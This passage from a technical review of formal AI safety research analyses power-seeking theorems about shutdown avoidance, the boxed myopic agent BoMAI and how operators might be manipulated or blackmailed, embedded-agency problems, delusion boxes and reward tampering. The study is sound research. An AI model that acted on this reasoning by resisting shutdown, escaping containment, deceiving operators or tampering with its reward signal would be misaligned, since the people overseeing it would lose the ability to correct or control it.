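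1 − [(1−γ^L)/2 + 3γ^L/4] = 1/2 − γ^L/4

| γ | Shutdown best, 1 intermediate state | Shutdown best, 20 intermediate states |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 37.5% | 50.0% |
| 0.9 | 27.5% | 47.0% |
| 0.99 | 25.3% | 29.6% |

An agent with a short horizon is, on average, close to indifferent between shutdown and survival, because it heavily discounts the distant end states that make survival attractive. Adding more end states hardly changes this. With a thousand end states, γ = 0.9 and 20 intermediate states, shutdown is still best with probability 44%, compared with 0.1% for an agent that maximises its long-run average reward.

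The results change again if the four rewards do not come from the same distribution. Suppose the designers fix the reward for shutdown at 0.9 and leave the other three uniform. The average-reward agent then prefers shutdown whenever the other three rewards are all below 0.9, which has probability 0.9³, or about 73%. The probability falls to 12.5% if the shutdown reward is 0.5. If it is 0, as in the break-even formula, the agent never prefers shutdown.

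The theorem about most reward functions still holds in the 73% case. The orbit also includes three distributions that give the fixed reward of 0.9 to a different end state, and in each of those shutdown is best only about 9% of the time. Avoiding shutdown is therefore more likely to be best in three of the four distributions, even though the agent the designers built will probably accept shutdown. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that their count gives every member of an orbit equal weight, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They add that it may still be hard to find the members that don't lead to harmful power-seeking.

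### What the theorems assume

Like AIμ, the agent knows its environment from the start, so it already knows whether a button will switch it off. Turner and colleagues left partially observable environments to future work.

The modelled agent also follows an optimal policy, although learned policies are rarely optimal in complicated environments. Turner and colleagues expect their main conclusions to carry over to learned policies, but their theorems do not prove this.

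The model assigns rewards to states rather than to histories. To penalise an agent for reaching a state by ignoring an order, the designers have to split that state into two versions, one for an agent that obeyed and one for an agent that did not. This changes the number of end states, which determines the odds.

The figure of 1/4 comes from treating shutdown as one state among others, with a reward drawn in the same way as theirs. For AIXI, by contrast, the range of rewards can determine in advance whether death is the worst outcome or the best.

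Turner and colleagues' theorems also do not fully support the warning they draw from them. The average-reward theorem covers where an agent ends up more than how it gets there. In one of their environments, seeking more power is suboptimal for most reward functions, because a few functions with very high values can raise a state's average power without making it the best choice for the majority. Their measure of power changes continuously as γ approaches 1, so an action that strictly gains power at γ = 1 also does so at values close to 1. They left to future work the corresponding question about which actions are optimal. Their statement that far-sighted agents will tend to gather resources at the expense of others is a conjecture.

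### Decision-makers that can be pointed at different targets

The swapping argument does not require an optimal agent. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) presents work with Prasad Tadepalli that extends the argument to what they call parametrically retargetable decision-makers. Roughly, a decision-maker is retargetable if changing its parameters can redirect it from one outcome to another. The parameters could be a reward function or some other setting of the agent's decision procedure.

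Suppose an unreliable agent in the example with four end states goes to its favourite with probability 0.7 and to each of the others with probability 0.1. If the rewards are 3, 2, 1 and 0, shutdown is the favourite in 6 of the 24 ways to assign them. The agent accepts shutdown 70% of the time in those 6 assignments and 10% of the time in the other 18. It therefore usually avoids shutdown under most assignments, even though it misses its favourite 30% of the time. An agent that always takes the first action on its list, whatever its rewards, is not retargetable, so the argument gives no reason to expect it to avoid shutdown.

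Turner argues that useful training processes are often retargetable. This is plausible because people want to use the same method to train systems for different jobs. He also reports lower bounds on the strength of the tendency, which show that a larger share of parameter settings leads to power-seeking when more power is at stake. The extension covers more kinds of agent but keeps the same way of counting. As *The Veto Variable* points out, "tends to" still refers to the goals in an orbit, so the theorem does not describe any particular agent.

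### Gallow's even odds

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow also imagines an agent with random goals, but he reaches a much weaker conclusion. His agent, Sia, is superintelligent, and nobody knows what she wants. Gallow assigns each possible world a number for how well it would satisfy her desires. He draws these numbers independently from distributions symmetric around a common average, then asks which action Sia would choose in a given decision.

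If Sia makes a single choice between two actions with different expected consequences, she is equally likely to choose either. The difference between their expected utilities is a weighted sum of the random numbers assigned to the worlds, with positive weights on worlds that the first action makes more likely and negative weights on worlds that the second makes more likely. The weights add up to zero, so the common average cancels out, and symmetry makes the sum as likely to be positive as negative. This holds even if one action is "resist shutdown" and the other is "accept it". Gallow concludes that, if we know nothing about Sia's desires, we shouldn't give better than even odds that she will choose what promotes her survival. He says the same about gathering resources and improving her own cognition.

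He does find three biases. Sia tends to preserve her desires, to prefer actions that leave less to chance, and to prefer actions that give her more choices later.

The bias against chance comes from averaging. Suppose Sia has three options, one of which leads to a definite world while each of the others leads to one of four further worlds with equal probability. If the utilities of these worlds are drawn from a normal distribution, she picks the definite option with a probability of about 40% and each of the others with a probability of about 30%. The expected utility of a gamble is an average of four draws, so it tends to lie near the middle, whereas a single draw is more often the highest or the lowest of the three.

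The bias towards later choices explains most of the gap between Gallow's even odds and the 3/4 chance of avoiding shutdown in the example with four end states. If a fair lottery decides which of the other three states an agent reaches when it stays on, the agent compares the reward for shutdown with the average reward of those three. When the rewards have a symmetric distribution, its chance of avoiding shutdown then falls from 3/4 to 1/2. Survival was favoured only because an agent that survived could pick the best of three outcomes. A single choice with fixed consequences leaves out this later choice, so there seems little reason to expect it to show a preference for staying alive. Omohundro's chess robot does have later choices, and it has a reason to keep running because it will go on choosing moves.

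Gallow argues that a bias towards later choices is not the same as a bias towards survival or power, though they may coincide in particular decisions. His other main objection is that acquiring resources may not be worth what the agent gives up. Bostrom inferred that, since resources would help an agent, it will probably pursue them. Gallow replies that a billion dollars would help him too, but he won't try to earn it because he doesn't value the money more than the time it would take. An agent that only wants to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would defeat its own purpose by stopping to accumulate resources. In the break-even formula, this means that k may be large.

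*The Veto Variable* answers Gallow without using random goals. If a goal requires the agent to keep operating for some time, the goal itself implies that an earlier shutdown would make it harder to achieve. The paper concedes that we cannot predict what an agent will do from the direction of an incentive without knowing its size. The reply is sound, but it relies again on Omohundro's premises and leaves open how many goals satisfy them.

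### Survival as a larger set of options

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) replies to Gallow and to an earlier paper by David Thorstad, and tries to recover what was right in the original claim. He uses decision trees with a finite number of final outcomes and an agent that maximises expected utility. The agent's utility function is drawn at random from a distribution that must treat all outcomes alike, rule out no possible function, and almost never give every outcome the same value. The utilities need not be independent or uniformly distributed.

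A strategy gives each final outcome some probability, and Tarsney calls the result a lottery. In his simplest sense of power, one position is more powerful than another if it offers all the same lotteries and at least one more. He proves that a random agent is strictly more likely to choose the more powerful position. If the extra lotteries surround the old ones in every direction, the agent chooses the more powerful position with probability 1, because it can always improve on its best old lottery by moving a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one.

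A destroyed agent can do nothing, so it faces a single lottery over outcomes. A surviving agent could get the same lottery by doing nothing, and it usually has others, so survival offers at least as much power as destruction and nearly always more. Tarsney says that this argument involves some idealisation. People may treat an idle machine differently from one they have switched off, and an agent that has to use resources to survive can no longer reproduce exactly what would have happened without it. He accepts that in real choices, one option rarely, if ever, offers everything that the other does. His result also implies that some agents will accept a small risk of a bad outcome to reach a more powerful position, so it applies slightly beyond cases where gaining power has no downside.

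Counting options without regard to which outcomes they involve gives a weaker result. In Tarsney's example, going up gives outcome 1 with probability 1/2, outcome 2 with probability 1/3 and outcome 3 with probability 1/6. Going down lets the agent choose between probabilities of (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). The first is the lottery for going up with outcomes 1 and 2 exchanged, and the second is an extra option. The extra option doesn't make the agent more likely to go down, because an agent that prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 goes up, one with the opposite preference goes down, and the two preferences are equally likely.

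Tarsney also proves that no measure of power with this kind of predictive value can rank every pair of options. He concludes that the tendency to seek power is real but may predict little, except for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power.

### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, addresses the larger argument that AI systems will seek so much power that they permanently disempower humanity. He first objects that Turner and colleagues prove a different claim. An agent that resists shutdown need not want to take over the world, and an agent that tries to put itself in a better position to achieve its goals may have the goal of benefiting people. This is a reasonable objection to the larger argument, but it does not count against the result about shutdown.

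His next objection does affect that result. He replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of states called Dreamland, which the agent can move around in freely but never leave. Each state there corresponds to a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything available in the other rooms, so by the theorem most reward functions favour going in. In the example with three other end states, a Dreamland of 100 states with independent rewards would contain the best end state with probability 100/103, or about 97%.

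Thorstad presents this as a dilemma. If the result is right, designers can make agents harmless by offering them Dreamland. If a sophisticated agent would regard all the dream states as much the same, then counting states is a poor guide to what it will do. The original argument that agents would avoid shutdown relied on such counting.

The second option seems more likely. The result depends on how many outcomes the agent's goal distinguishes, which a Markov decision process does not determine. The same applies to the states outside Dreamland, since an agent that values all three end states equally has only even odds of avoiding shutdown. A running agent can probably choose among more outcomes that matter to its goal than one that is off, so the tendency to avoid shutdown may remain, but figures like 1/4 and 97% reflect how the modeller divides up the world. Tarsney's simplest argument for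 survival avoids this problem because it compares the options directly instead of counting them.

Thorstad's last objection is that we learn little about an actual agent by reassigning its rewards. Suppose an agent values shutdown at 3 and everything else at 2 or less. It will shut down, even though most rearrangements of its values would make it do otherwise. Those rearrangements would matter if the agent could easily have had one of them as its actual values, but Thorstad sees no reason to assume this. He compares the agent to a person who would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Adding blackmail and murder to the person's options creates many more rearrangements that favour crime, but it doesn't make the person any more likely to commit a crime.

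This is the same issue as with the shutdown reward fixed at 0.9. Turner and colleagues' theorem applies best when we know nothing about how an agent got its goal, but designers choose rewards and training for a purpose. We would have to study training to learn whether their choices make shutdown-seeking goals more or less common, because a theorem about permutations can't show this.

### An agent that stops looking at the end of the episode

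Designers who can't control which goal an agent ends up with may still be able to control how far ahead it looks. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2020) describes Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), an agent that is supposed to have no reason to seek power in the outside world, whatever its task.

BoMAI works in episodes with a fixed number of steps and chooses its actions to maximise only its total reward for the current episode. It runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. At each step it prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. If the operator presses the button that opens the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and any remaining steps have a reward of 0. The next episode can't begin until an operator is inside and the door has locked again.

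BoMAI can affect the outside world only through what the operator does after leaving. By then it has received every reward it tries to maximise, so a plan to gain power outside would not increase those rewards.

The argument depends on both the box and the short horizon. In the same room, an agent that cared about later episodes could gain by persuading the operator to do something outside the room that would increase its future rewards. An agent that cared only about the current episode but had an internet connection could gain by seizing control of something before the episode ended.

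BoMAI still has some incentive to preserve itself inside the room. If there are j steps left and it expects a reward of r at each, it would give up as much as jr to stop the operator from opening the door early. But it loses no reward if someone switches it off between episodes. Cohen and colleagues accept that BoMAI may seek power within the box.

### What the box depends on

The reasoning so far assumes that BoMAI understands its situation, but it has to learn how the world works. Suppose it considers two models of its reward, one in which the reward is the number the operator types and another in which it is the number stored in the computer's memory. The two make identical predictions as long as nobody has tampered with the memory, so past experience can't rule out the second. Under that model, BoMAI might gain by tricking the operator into starting an outside process that later alters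 the stored number.

Cohen and colleagues deal with the problem through the prior, multiplying a model's starting weight by β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1 and ℓ is the memory the model needs to calculate what happens during an episode. A model in which the outside world affects the current rewards has to track that world during the episode. A model without this link can treat the outside world as frozen and update it between episodes, when memory use isn't penalised. If the first kind of model needs 100 more memory cells, then at β = 0.9 its weight is lower by a factor of about 38,000, other things being equal. Observations that both models predict equally well can't reverse this difference.

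BoMAI also plans with only its most probable model, unlike AIXI, which averages over all of its models. This seems important because an agent that is otherwise indifferent to the outside world could be swayed by a model with very little weight if acting on it did not reduce the agent's expected reward.

Cohen and colleagues prove that, as β approaches 0, the probability approaches 1 that BoMAI eventually settles permanently on models in which outside events caused by its actions don't affect its current rewards. The proof requires several conditions:

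- Accurate models of the dangerous kind must need more memory than the true model. Cohen and colleagues offer only indirect evidence for this, which is that among the better agents on a public leaderboard, those for larger environments used more memory.
- The true environment must be among BoMAI's candidates. The list therefore has to be so large that nobody could run the algorithm.
- No information may leave the room while the door is closed, and nobody may have tampered with the computer.

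The result also holds only in the limit. Cohen and colleagues argue informally that BoMAI would be safe earlier, because it would learn that opening the door ends its rewards, well before it knew enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. A human mentor, who chooses the actions in some early episodes, could teach it this. They also prove that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward per episode as the mentor would, so it can be useful despite its short horizon.

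The reward still depends on the operator's judgement. If the operator asks for a solution to a problem, BoMAI has a reason to give a convincing answer, which has to be correct only if the operator can tell the difference. Cohen and colleagues think people could fix this fault by trial and error, for example by asking BoMAI in the next episode for the best argument against its proposal.

Cohen and colleagues take blackmail more seriously. BoMAI could threaten to cause damage outside unless the operator gives it a high reward, and since it does not care about the outside world, it would have no reason to withdraw the threat afterwards. They reply that BoMAI can act outside only through the operator, who could prevent the damage by leaving the room and doing nothing. But they acknowledge that an operator might carry out BoMAI's plans unknowingly, and such an operator would not know what to avoid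 doing.

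## Agents whose code and inputs are part of the world

Cohen and colleagues' guarantee for BoMAI holds only if nobody has tampered with its computer. The standard model makes a similar assumption about every agent, because it places the agent outside its environment. The agent receives percepts and outputs actions, but nothing in the environment can change the rule that turns percepts into actions. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare such an agent to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but is not inside the game.

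A program on a real computer is part of the world, and so are its memory and the channel that carries its reward. Theorists call an agent embedded when their model allows for this. Embedding can weaken or strengthen self-preservation. An agent that can't represent damage to its own code may fail to protect that code. If an agent controls its own reward signal, it may have little reason to do anything except protect its code.

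### The anvil problem

The Alignment Forum's *Anvil Problem* quotes AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's complaint that AIXI will at some point drop an anvil on its own head "just to see what happens". The complaint is based on two features of AIXI's definition.

AIXI calculates the value of an action by assuming that it will choose the best available action at every later step up to its horizon. Suppose an agent with γ = 0.9 earns 1 per step, and a blow to its computer would leave it with a faulty program that earns only 0.5 per step from then on. By the break-even formula, preventing the damage is worth up to 0.5 × 9 = 4.5. An agent that assumes it will always choose the best action calculates a loss of 0, because the same good actions are still available after the blow, so it would give up no reward to prevent the damage.

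The other feature is AIXI's list of candidate environments. None of them can contain a machine that runs AIXI, because AIXI is harder to compute than any of them. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* points out that the same problem arises when AIXI interacts with a second AIXI, since the true environment is then not on the list.

AIXI can still foresee some kinds of destruction, because its candidate environments can include ones where all percepts end or the reward is 0 forever. In *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2013 interview published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the computer scientist Laurent Orseau explains that a standard agent can predict that an anvil will crush its sensors and limbs, because these belong to the environment. Orseau thinks the standard model is quite safe to use as long as the agent's "skull" and "brain" are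 unbreakable, do not age and are immune to drugs, heat and magnetic fields. The model has difficulty when percepts keep arriving but the program that responds to them has changed. *The Problem with AIXI* describes a similar problem with memory, where AIXI remains confident that damage to its body will never corrupt its memories, whatever it learns about its hardware.

According to the same essay, Hutter's proposed remedy is to have a person watch AIXI and lower its reward as soon as it starts to lift the anvil. This could teach the agent to avoid dangers that the person recognises in time, but not that it runs on a computer. It could therefore still fail to foresee a new kind of damage.

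The Alignment Forum entry also mentions a possible patch, which redefines how AIXI behaves after actions it would not have chosen. The agent reconstructs from its past percepts what it would have done and compares this with what its body actually did. If engineers interfere with its hardware in small, harmless ways, the agent can learn that interference makes its body do the wrong thing, and can infer that an anvil would have the same effect permanently. The agent still doesn't represent itself as a program on a computer, but it has a reason to protect the computer.

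A physical approximation of AIXI might also fail even if nothing could destroy it. *AIXI and Existential Despair* imagines one in an indestructible box, connected to the outside world by an input wire and an output wire. If the agent learns the laws of physics well enough, those laws may seem to explain the signals on the output wire without any contribution from its choices. The essay argues that the agent would probably come to doubt that its decisions have any effect, and then behave erratically. The agent fails because its model of the world has no proper place for its own decisions.

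### Moving the agent into the environment

In *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents*, Orseau and Ring (2011) took a first step by letting an AIXI-like agent modify its own code and letting the environment read that code but not change it. Such an agent is mortal in a new sense, because it can turn itself into a program that no longer pursues its goal.

Several agents have been tested with a thought experiment called the Simpleton Gambit, in which the environment offers the agent a very high reward if it turns itself into a program that can only take some default action. LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit* explains that a utility maximiser accepts a genuine offer because nothing else it could do is worth as much. Suppose the agent now earns 0.6 per step, and accepting would bring 1 per step forever if the offer is genuine and 0 forever if it is false. The agent should accept if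 it thinks the probability that the offer is genuine is above 0.6. A reward maximiser therefore protects its intelligence only as long as keeping it brings more reward than giving it up.

Orseau and the AI researcher Mark Ring went further the next year in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012). They begin by placing the agent's code and memory inside the environment, which can change both. At each step the agent proposes its own next version, and the environment determines which version runs. An external device still executes the code instantly, however long the calculation. Orseau and Ring call this a space-embedded agent.

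Their second model removes the external device, so the environment also does the agent's computing. The agent then has only as much time and memory as its world provides. The value of this space-time-embedded agent is

V(π₁…πₜ₋₁) = Σ ρ(πₜ | π₁…πₜ₋₁) [γₜ u(π₁…πₜ) + V(π₁…πₜ)]

Here πₜ is the content of the agent's block of memory at step t, and the sum runs over everything that block could contain. The probability ρ describes how the world changes the block, u scores the resulting history, and γₜ is the weight of step t. There are no separate actions or observations, since both are changes in the shared memory. The only thing left to choose is the initial program π₁, which the programmers select subject to a limit on its length.

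This changes what it means for an agent to have a goal, because the function u determines which initial program is best, but the program need not represent u. Orseau and Ring illustrate this with a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change according to fixed rules. The agent starts as a square of cells, and u is 1 as long as a certain pattern, its "heart", remains intact. Patterns called gliders may arrive from outside and destroy the heart. The best initial program is the one whose heart is expected to survive longest. Self-preservation is the agent's final goal in this example because the modellers defined u this way. The agent may also drift away from its original cells, and the boundary between agent and environment may disappear.

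An environment that contains the agent's code can also reward agents for their code instead of their actions. Orseau and Ring point out that for any agent, there is an environment that always gives that agent a reward of 0 and every other agent a reward of 1. No reward-maximising agent can therefore do as well as every other agent in all environments, even in the long run. In that environment, the agent that receives 0 would gain by changing its own code, which is the reverse of the usual conclusion about self-preservation.

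In *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, Orseau and Ring (2012) let the environment alter the agent's record of the past and found that in some environments only random behaviour is optimal. For example, suppose an agent is rewarded if it goes left once and right once, in either order, but the environment erases its memory between the two moves. An agent that follows a fixed rule makes the same move twice and always fails, but one that tosses a coin before each move succeeds half the time. In the standard model, AIXI has perfect memory, so it can be optimal without randomness.

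An embedded agent that wants to improve its own program also has to reason about what its successor will do. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, studied this in a similar model, with agents that approve a change to their code only if they can find a proof about its consequences. Such an agent may approve obviously bad changes if its proof system is so strong that it becomes inconsistent, and can't approve even obviously good ones if the system is too weak.

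### How well do embedded versions of AIXI work?

Some critics think Orseau and Ring's last model is too general. Wyeth and Hutter accept that it seems to capture all the problems of embedded agents, but doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is a useful account of intelligence. In the MIRI interview, Orseau responds to this kind of objection by saying that the framework does include stones as well as agents, but so does the real world. An AI system that can copy itself and spread across many computers may have no clear boundary. He is probably right about the world, but a model that treats every pattern of bits as a possible agent is little help in predicting what an agent will do.

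Wyeth and Hutter studied a smaller change to AIXI. Their joint AIXI predicts actions and percepts as one sequence, as if the same laws produced both. Researchers had usually assumed, without proof, that this approach fails. Ordinary AIXI treats the agent's actions as inputs, and only percepts change the weights of its hypotheses. Joint AIXI treats actions as evidence too, so a hypothesis gains weight if it predicted what the agent did.

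This can prevent the agent from learning even a trivial environment. Suppose every action is 0 or 1 and the environment returns the same digit. Wyeth and Hutter show that for some sequence of actions, joint AIXI never becomes permanently confident that the next digit will be a copy. The probability it assigns to the whole run of correct copies tends to 0, whereas under ordinary AIXI's mixture that probability stays above a fixed positive number. The harmful sequence must be incomputable, and in the proof an adversary chooses it. Joint AIXI might never choose such actions itself, so the result does not show that the agent would behave badly in practice.

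Joint AIXI's predictions are semimeasures, so their probabilities can add up to less than 1. Rescaling them to add up to 1 at each step changes the result, and the agent then eventually learns to predict any deterministic environment, whatever actions it takes. Wyeth and Hutter think this probably doesn't extend to environments with chance in them, though the question is open.

Wyeth and Hutter are more optimistic about reflective AIXI, which researchers at MIRI developed. Its candidate environments may consult a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the same oracle. This puts the agent and its environments at the same level of computational difficulty, so an environment can contain another agent of the same kind. A related design, Self-AIXI, learns about its own policy and plans only one step ahead. Although reflective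 AIXI is the most promising answer to the anvil problem, it has unlimited computing power and so lacks the limits that made Orseau and Ring's model realistic. Wyeth and Hutter also say it is unclear how reflective AIXI would treat a chance to improve itself.

### The delusion box

When an agent is embedded in its world, its inputs can also be modified. Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* models this with a delusion box, which represents any way an agent can rewrite its own observations, such as reprogramming the hardware that delivers its reward.

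The environment consists of an inner environment and a box. The inner environment produces an observation, which passes through the box before it reaches the agent. At each step, the agent chooses both an ordinary action in the inner environment and a short program for the box, so it can do ordinary work and rewrite its observations at the same time. At first, the box passes everything on unchanged. Nobody in the inner environment can punish the agent for the program it chose, because the inner environment can't access the program. A real agent that tampered with its sensors would often have to take time away from its work and might be caught.

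The reward is part of the observation, so the agent can set the box to report the maximum reward of 1 at every step. Statement 1 says that a reward-maximising agent will use the box once it is confident enough that the box exists. Let P be the agent's probability that there is a box, and let r̄ be the average reward it expects without using it. Per step, the two choices are worth

- with the box: at least P × 1
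- without the box: at most P × r̄ + (1 − P) × 1

The first line assumes that an attempt to use a box that does not exist earns nothing. The second makes ordinary behaviour look as good as possible by assuming that, if there is no box, it earns the full reward of 1. The first value is larger than the second when

P > 1/(2 − r̄)

The threshold is 0.67 for an agent that expects 0.5 from ordinary behaviour and 0.91 for one that expects 0.9. An agent that expects more from ordinary behaviour needs to be more confident in the box because it has less to gain.

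These are upper bounds, so an agent may try to use the box at a much lower probability. Suppose that trying to use a non-existent box reduces reward by 0.1 compared with ordinary behaviour. The agent gains from trying when P(1 − r̄) exceeds 0.1(1 − P). The threshold for P falls to 0.17 when r̄ = 0.5 and to 0.5 when r̄ = 0.9. If a failed attempt loses no reward, any positive probability is enough.

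The argument doesn't explain how P becomes high. Ring and Orseau say in a footnote that the agent doesn't know at first that its actions have two parts. They assume that it has already explored its environment and that its estimate of P is as high as the argument needs. This is a substantial assumption, because an agent that starts with P = 0.01 needs evidence that favours the box by a factor of 198 to reach the 0.67 threshold, and by a factor of 990 to reach the 0.91 threshold. Statement 1 covers only what an agent does with a box it believes in, so it doesn't show that the agent will look for one, or that looking is safe or takes little effort.

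### Agents that want something other than reward

Ring and Orseau asked whether a different goal would make the box less attractive. They compared the reward agent with three others that plan the same way but have different utility functions.

The goal-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 when it achieves a fixed goal, which it can do only once, and each step of delay halves the value. The goal is defined by what the agent observes, so the agent can program the box to show observations that satisfy it. If this takes 3 steps and real success takes 10, the box is worth using whenever P is greater than 2^(−7), or about 0.8%. This threshold falls if real success takes longer and the box still takes 3 steps. If both routes take the same number of steps, the agent has no reason under this argument to use the box.

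The prediction-seeking agent scores 1 whenever it correctly predicts its next observation. It could learn how the inner environment works, but it makes more errors learning a complicated environment than a simple one. A predictor makes roughly −log₂ w errors before it learns something it initially gave weight w. If the true environment has weight 2^(−100), and all environments with a delusion box have combined weight 2^(−10), the agent makes about 100 errors learning the true environment but only about 10 learning that there is a box. It can then stop making errors by setting the box to produce the same observation forever.

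The knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many candidate environments as possible. It gains nothing by writing its own observations, because it already knows what they will be, and they can't rule out any environment with a box. In the MIRI interview, Orseau says that knowledge, unlike rewards, is not easy to fake, and suggests that knowledge-seeking may be the only non-trivial utility function with this property. The agent also avoids the usual trade-off between exploring and exploiting what it knows, since exploration is its goal.

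Ring and Orseau argue only that an optimal knowledge-seeking agent that already knows its true environment will not use the box consistently. They expect the learning agent to behave similarly. The original agent was designed for deterministic environments. Orseau acknowledges that it could mistake noise for information and stare at a detuned television forever, which he concedes one might call self-delusion. At the time of the interview, he was finishing work with Tor Lattimore and Hutter on a version without this fault.

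Ring and Orseau conclude from these comparisons that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. This seems to follow only if knowledge is what people want from the machine. The agent can't fake its goal, but its utility depends on which hypotheses it rules out, so it gives no weight to any harm its experiments do.

### A reward agent that only protects its code

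In the models discussed so far, nothing can happen to the agent itself. In the second half of their paper, Ring and Orseau let the environment both read and modify the agent's code. As with the space-embedded agent, an external device runs the code, and the environment determines which version runs next.

Ring and Orseau define a survival agent, which gets a utility of 1 when its code is the same as at the start and 0 otherwise. It has no other goal. Statement 6 says that, under certain conditions, the optimal reward agent acts exactly like the optimal survival agent. The conditions describe a special case:

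- The agent can run only two programs, its original one and a "simpleton". The simpleton always takes the same action in the inner environment and sets the box to give a reward of 0.
- The box can change the reward without hiding anything. The agent still receives true information about the inner environment, including the reward it would have received without the box.
- The agent is optimal and already knows its environment, so it has nothing to learn about the box or the dangers to its code.

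As long as the agent has its original code, it sets the box to give a reward of 1. If it becomes the simpleton, its reward is 0. It therefore gets 1 exactly when its original code is running, as does the survival agent. The two agents also have the same horizon, so the same policy is optimal for both. The agent still has to watch for threats to its code, and it can do so because the box does not stop it from observing the world.

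This conclusion is more extreme than Omohundro's. His chess robot avoided shutdown so that it could play chess, but the reward agent with a delusion box no longer has any reason to do the task its designers gave it, and it acts the same way whatever rewards they choose for the inner environment.

The two agents are no longer equivalent if the first condition changes. If the simpleton set the box to 1 instead of 0, the reward agent would lose nothing by becoming the simpleton, while the survival agent would still resist. If the simpleton gave a reward of 0.9, the reward agent would have a tenth as much to lose as in the original case. If there were also a third possible program, smarter than the original and also setting the box to 1, the reward agent could accept this upgrade, but the survival agent would have to refuse it. The reward agent protects its code only because the modellers have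 allowed no other way to secure its supply of reward.

The second condition matters because an agent can't watch for danger while it is replacing its observations. Ring and Orseau expect that the goal-seeking agent, which faces this conflict, would either pursue its goal honestly or first find a safe state in which to use the box for long enough. It might do this by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating. The prediction-seeking agent has a similar problem, because it must make prediction errors to learn about threats. It behaves much like a survival agent if it already knows its environment and the only alternative program is a simpleton that passes on the real, hard-to-predict observations. If it has to learn its environment, it may find the box too attractive to keep watching the world.

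The knowledge-seeking agent also has to protect its code, because it couldn't investigate anything if it became a simpleton. Keeping its code is necessary for learning but not sufficient, so it must do more than survive. Ring and Orseau say that the threat of death makes the agent more timid.

| Agent | Source of utility | Uses the box? | Behaviour when its code can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-maximising | reward received | yes | same as a survival agent in the special case |
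| Goal-seeking | observations that meet a goal | yes, if quicker | depends on the goal and the danger |
| Prediction-seeking | correct predictions | yes | much like a survival agent if it knows its environment |
| Knowledge-seeking | hypotheses ruled out | not consistently | protects its code but keeps investigating |

Ring and Orseau call these results statements and arguments, not theorems and proofs. They think it reasonable to assume that a learning reward agent will behave like the optimal one and match it in the limit. That assumption again requires the agent to learn about the box and the dangers to its code while remaining intact.

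### Treating reward as evidence

Ring and Orseau's reward agent uses the box because its goal is to maximise the reward it receives. A designer could instead give the agent a utility function over states of the world. A chess agent with such a function would value winning positions and would gain nothing from a sensor that falsely reported a win. But somebody has to write the utility function, which is hard for goals such as making people happy.

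In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) try to combine this approach with the convenience of rewards. Their agent does not know the true utility function u and treats reward as evidence about it. A judge sees the world state s and sends an inner reward u(s). The agent receives a reward r, which may differ from the inner reward if something has altered the signal.

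The agent has two sets of beliefs. B predicts which states its actions will lead to and which rewards it will receive there. C gives a probability to each possible utility function. The value of an action a is

V(a) = Σ B(s|a) B(r|s) C(u|s,r) u(s)

The sum covers all states, rewards and utility functions, so the agent judges each outcome by what it will believe about utility after seeing the reward.

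This is not enough to stop the agent from tampering with the signal. After receiving a reward of r in state s, the agent keeps only the utility functions for which u(s) = r. Its estimate of the state's utility is therefore r, and the whole formula reduces to expected reward. Everitt and Hutter give the example of a chess agent that considers two utility functions. It assigns a probability of 2/3 to the first, under which losing is worth −1, and 1/3 to the second, under which losing is worth +1. A neutral outcome is worth 0 under both. If the agent loses deliberately and fixes its sensor to report 1, it will conclude that the second function is correct. It assigns this plan a value of 1, compared with 0 for the neutral outcome, so it chooses to lose.

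Everitt and Hutter's solution is to restrict which actions the agent may take. An action is allowed only if, in every state it might lead to, B and C give each reward the same probability. In the example, C gives a reward of 1 after a loss a probability of 1/3. If the agent fixes its sensor, B gives that reward a probability of 1, so the action is forbidden. For allowed actions, they prove that the value reduces to

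V(a) = Σ B(s|a) C(u) u(s)

The received reward no longer appears in the formula. Losing is now worth (2/3 × −1) + (1/3 × 1) = −1/3, so the agent prefers the neutral outcome. It can still learn from the rewards it receives. The restriction only prevents it from choosing an action because of the direction in which the action will shift its beliefs. Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking for milk in a fridge. Seeing milk there should change your beliefs about whether there is any, but deciding to look should not, and holding a picture of milk in front of your eyes would be cheating.

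They also ran a small simulation with 20 states, each combining one of five situations with one of four settings of the reward signal. Rewards ran from −3 to 3, and there were ten possible utility functions. An ordinary reward agent always chose a state in which the signal was stuck at 3. The restricted agent worked out C from its reward predictions in two states that the experimenters knew were free of tampering. Under most settings, its allowed actions led only to states with an accurate signal.

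The result depends on several conditions, including that B and C agree wherever the signal is honest and that at least one allowed action exists. If B gave a reward a probability of 0.34 and C gave it 0.33, the rule would forbid an honest action. Everitt and Hutter do not know how well approximate agreement would work. Exact agreement may be the hardest condition to meet, because a real agent would have to estimate both sets of beliefs from limited data.

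The signal must also stay accurate unless the agent deliberately alters it. The theorem removes the agent's incentive to tamper with the signal, but it doesn't rule out tampering by others or by accident. A sensor stuck at 0 passes the test in the neutral state of the chess example, since both utility functions predict 0 there. Everitt and Hutter think accidental tampering is unlikely because tampering usually takes deliberate effort.

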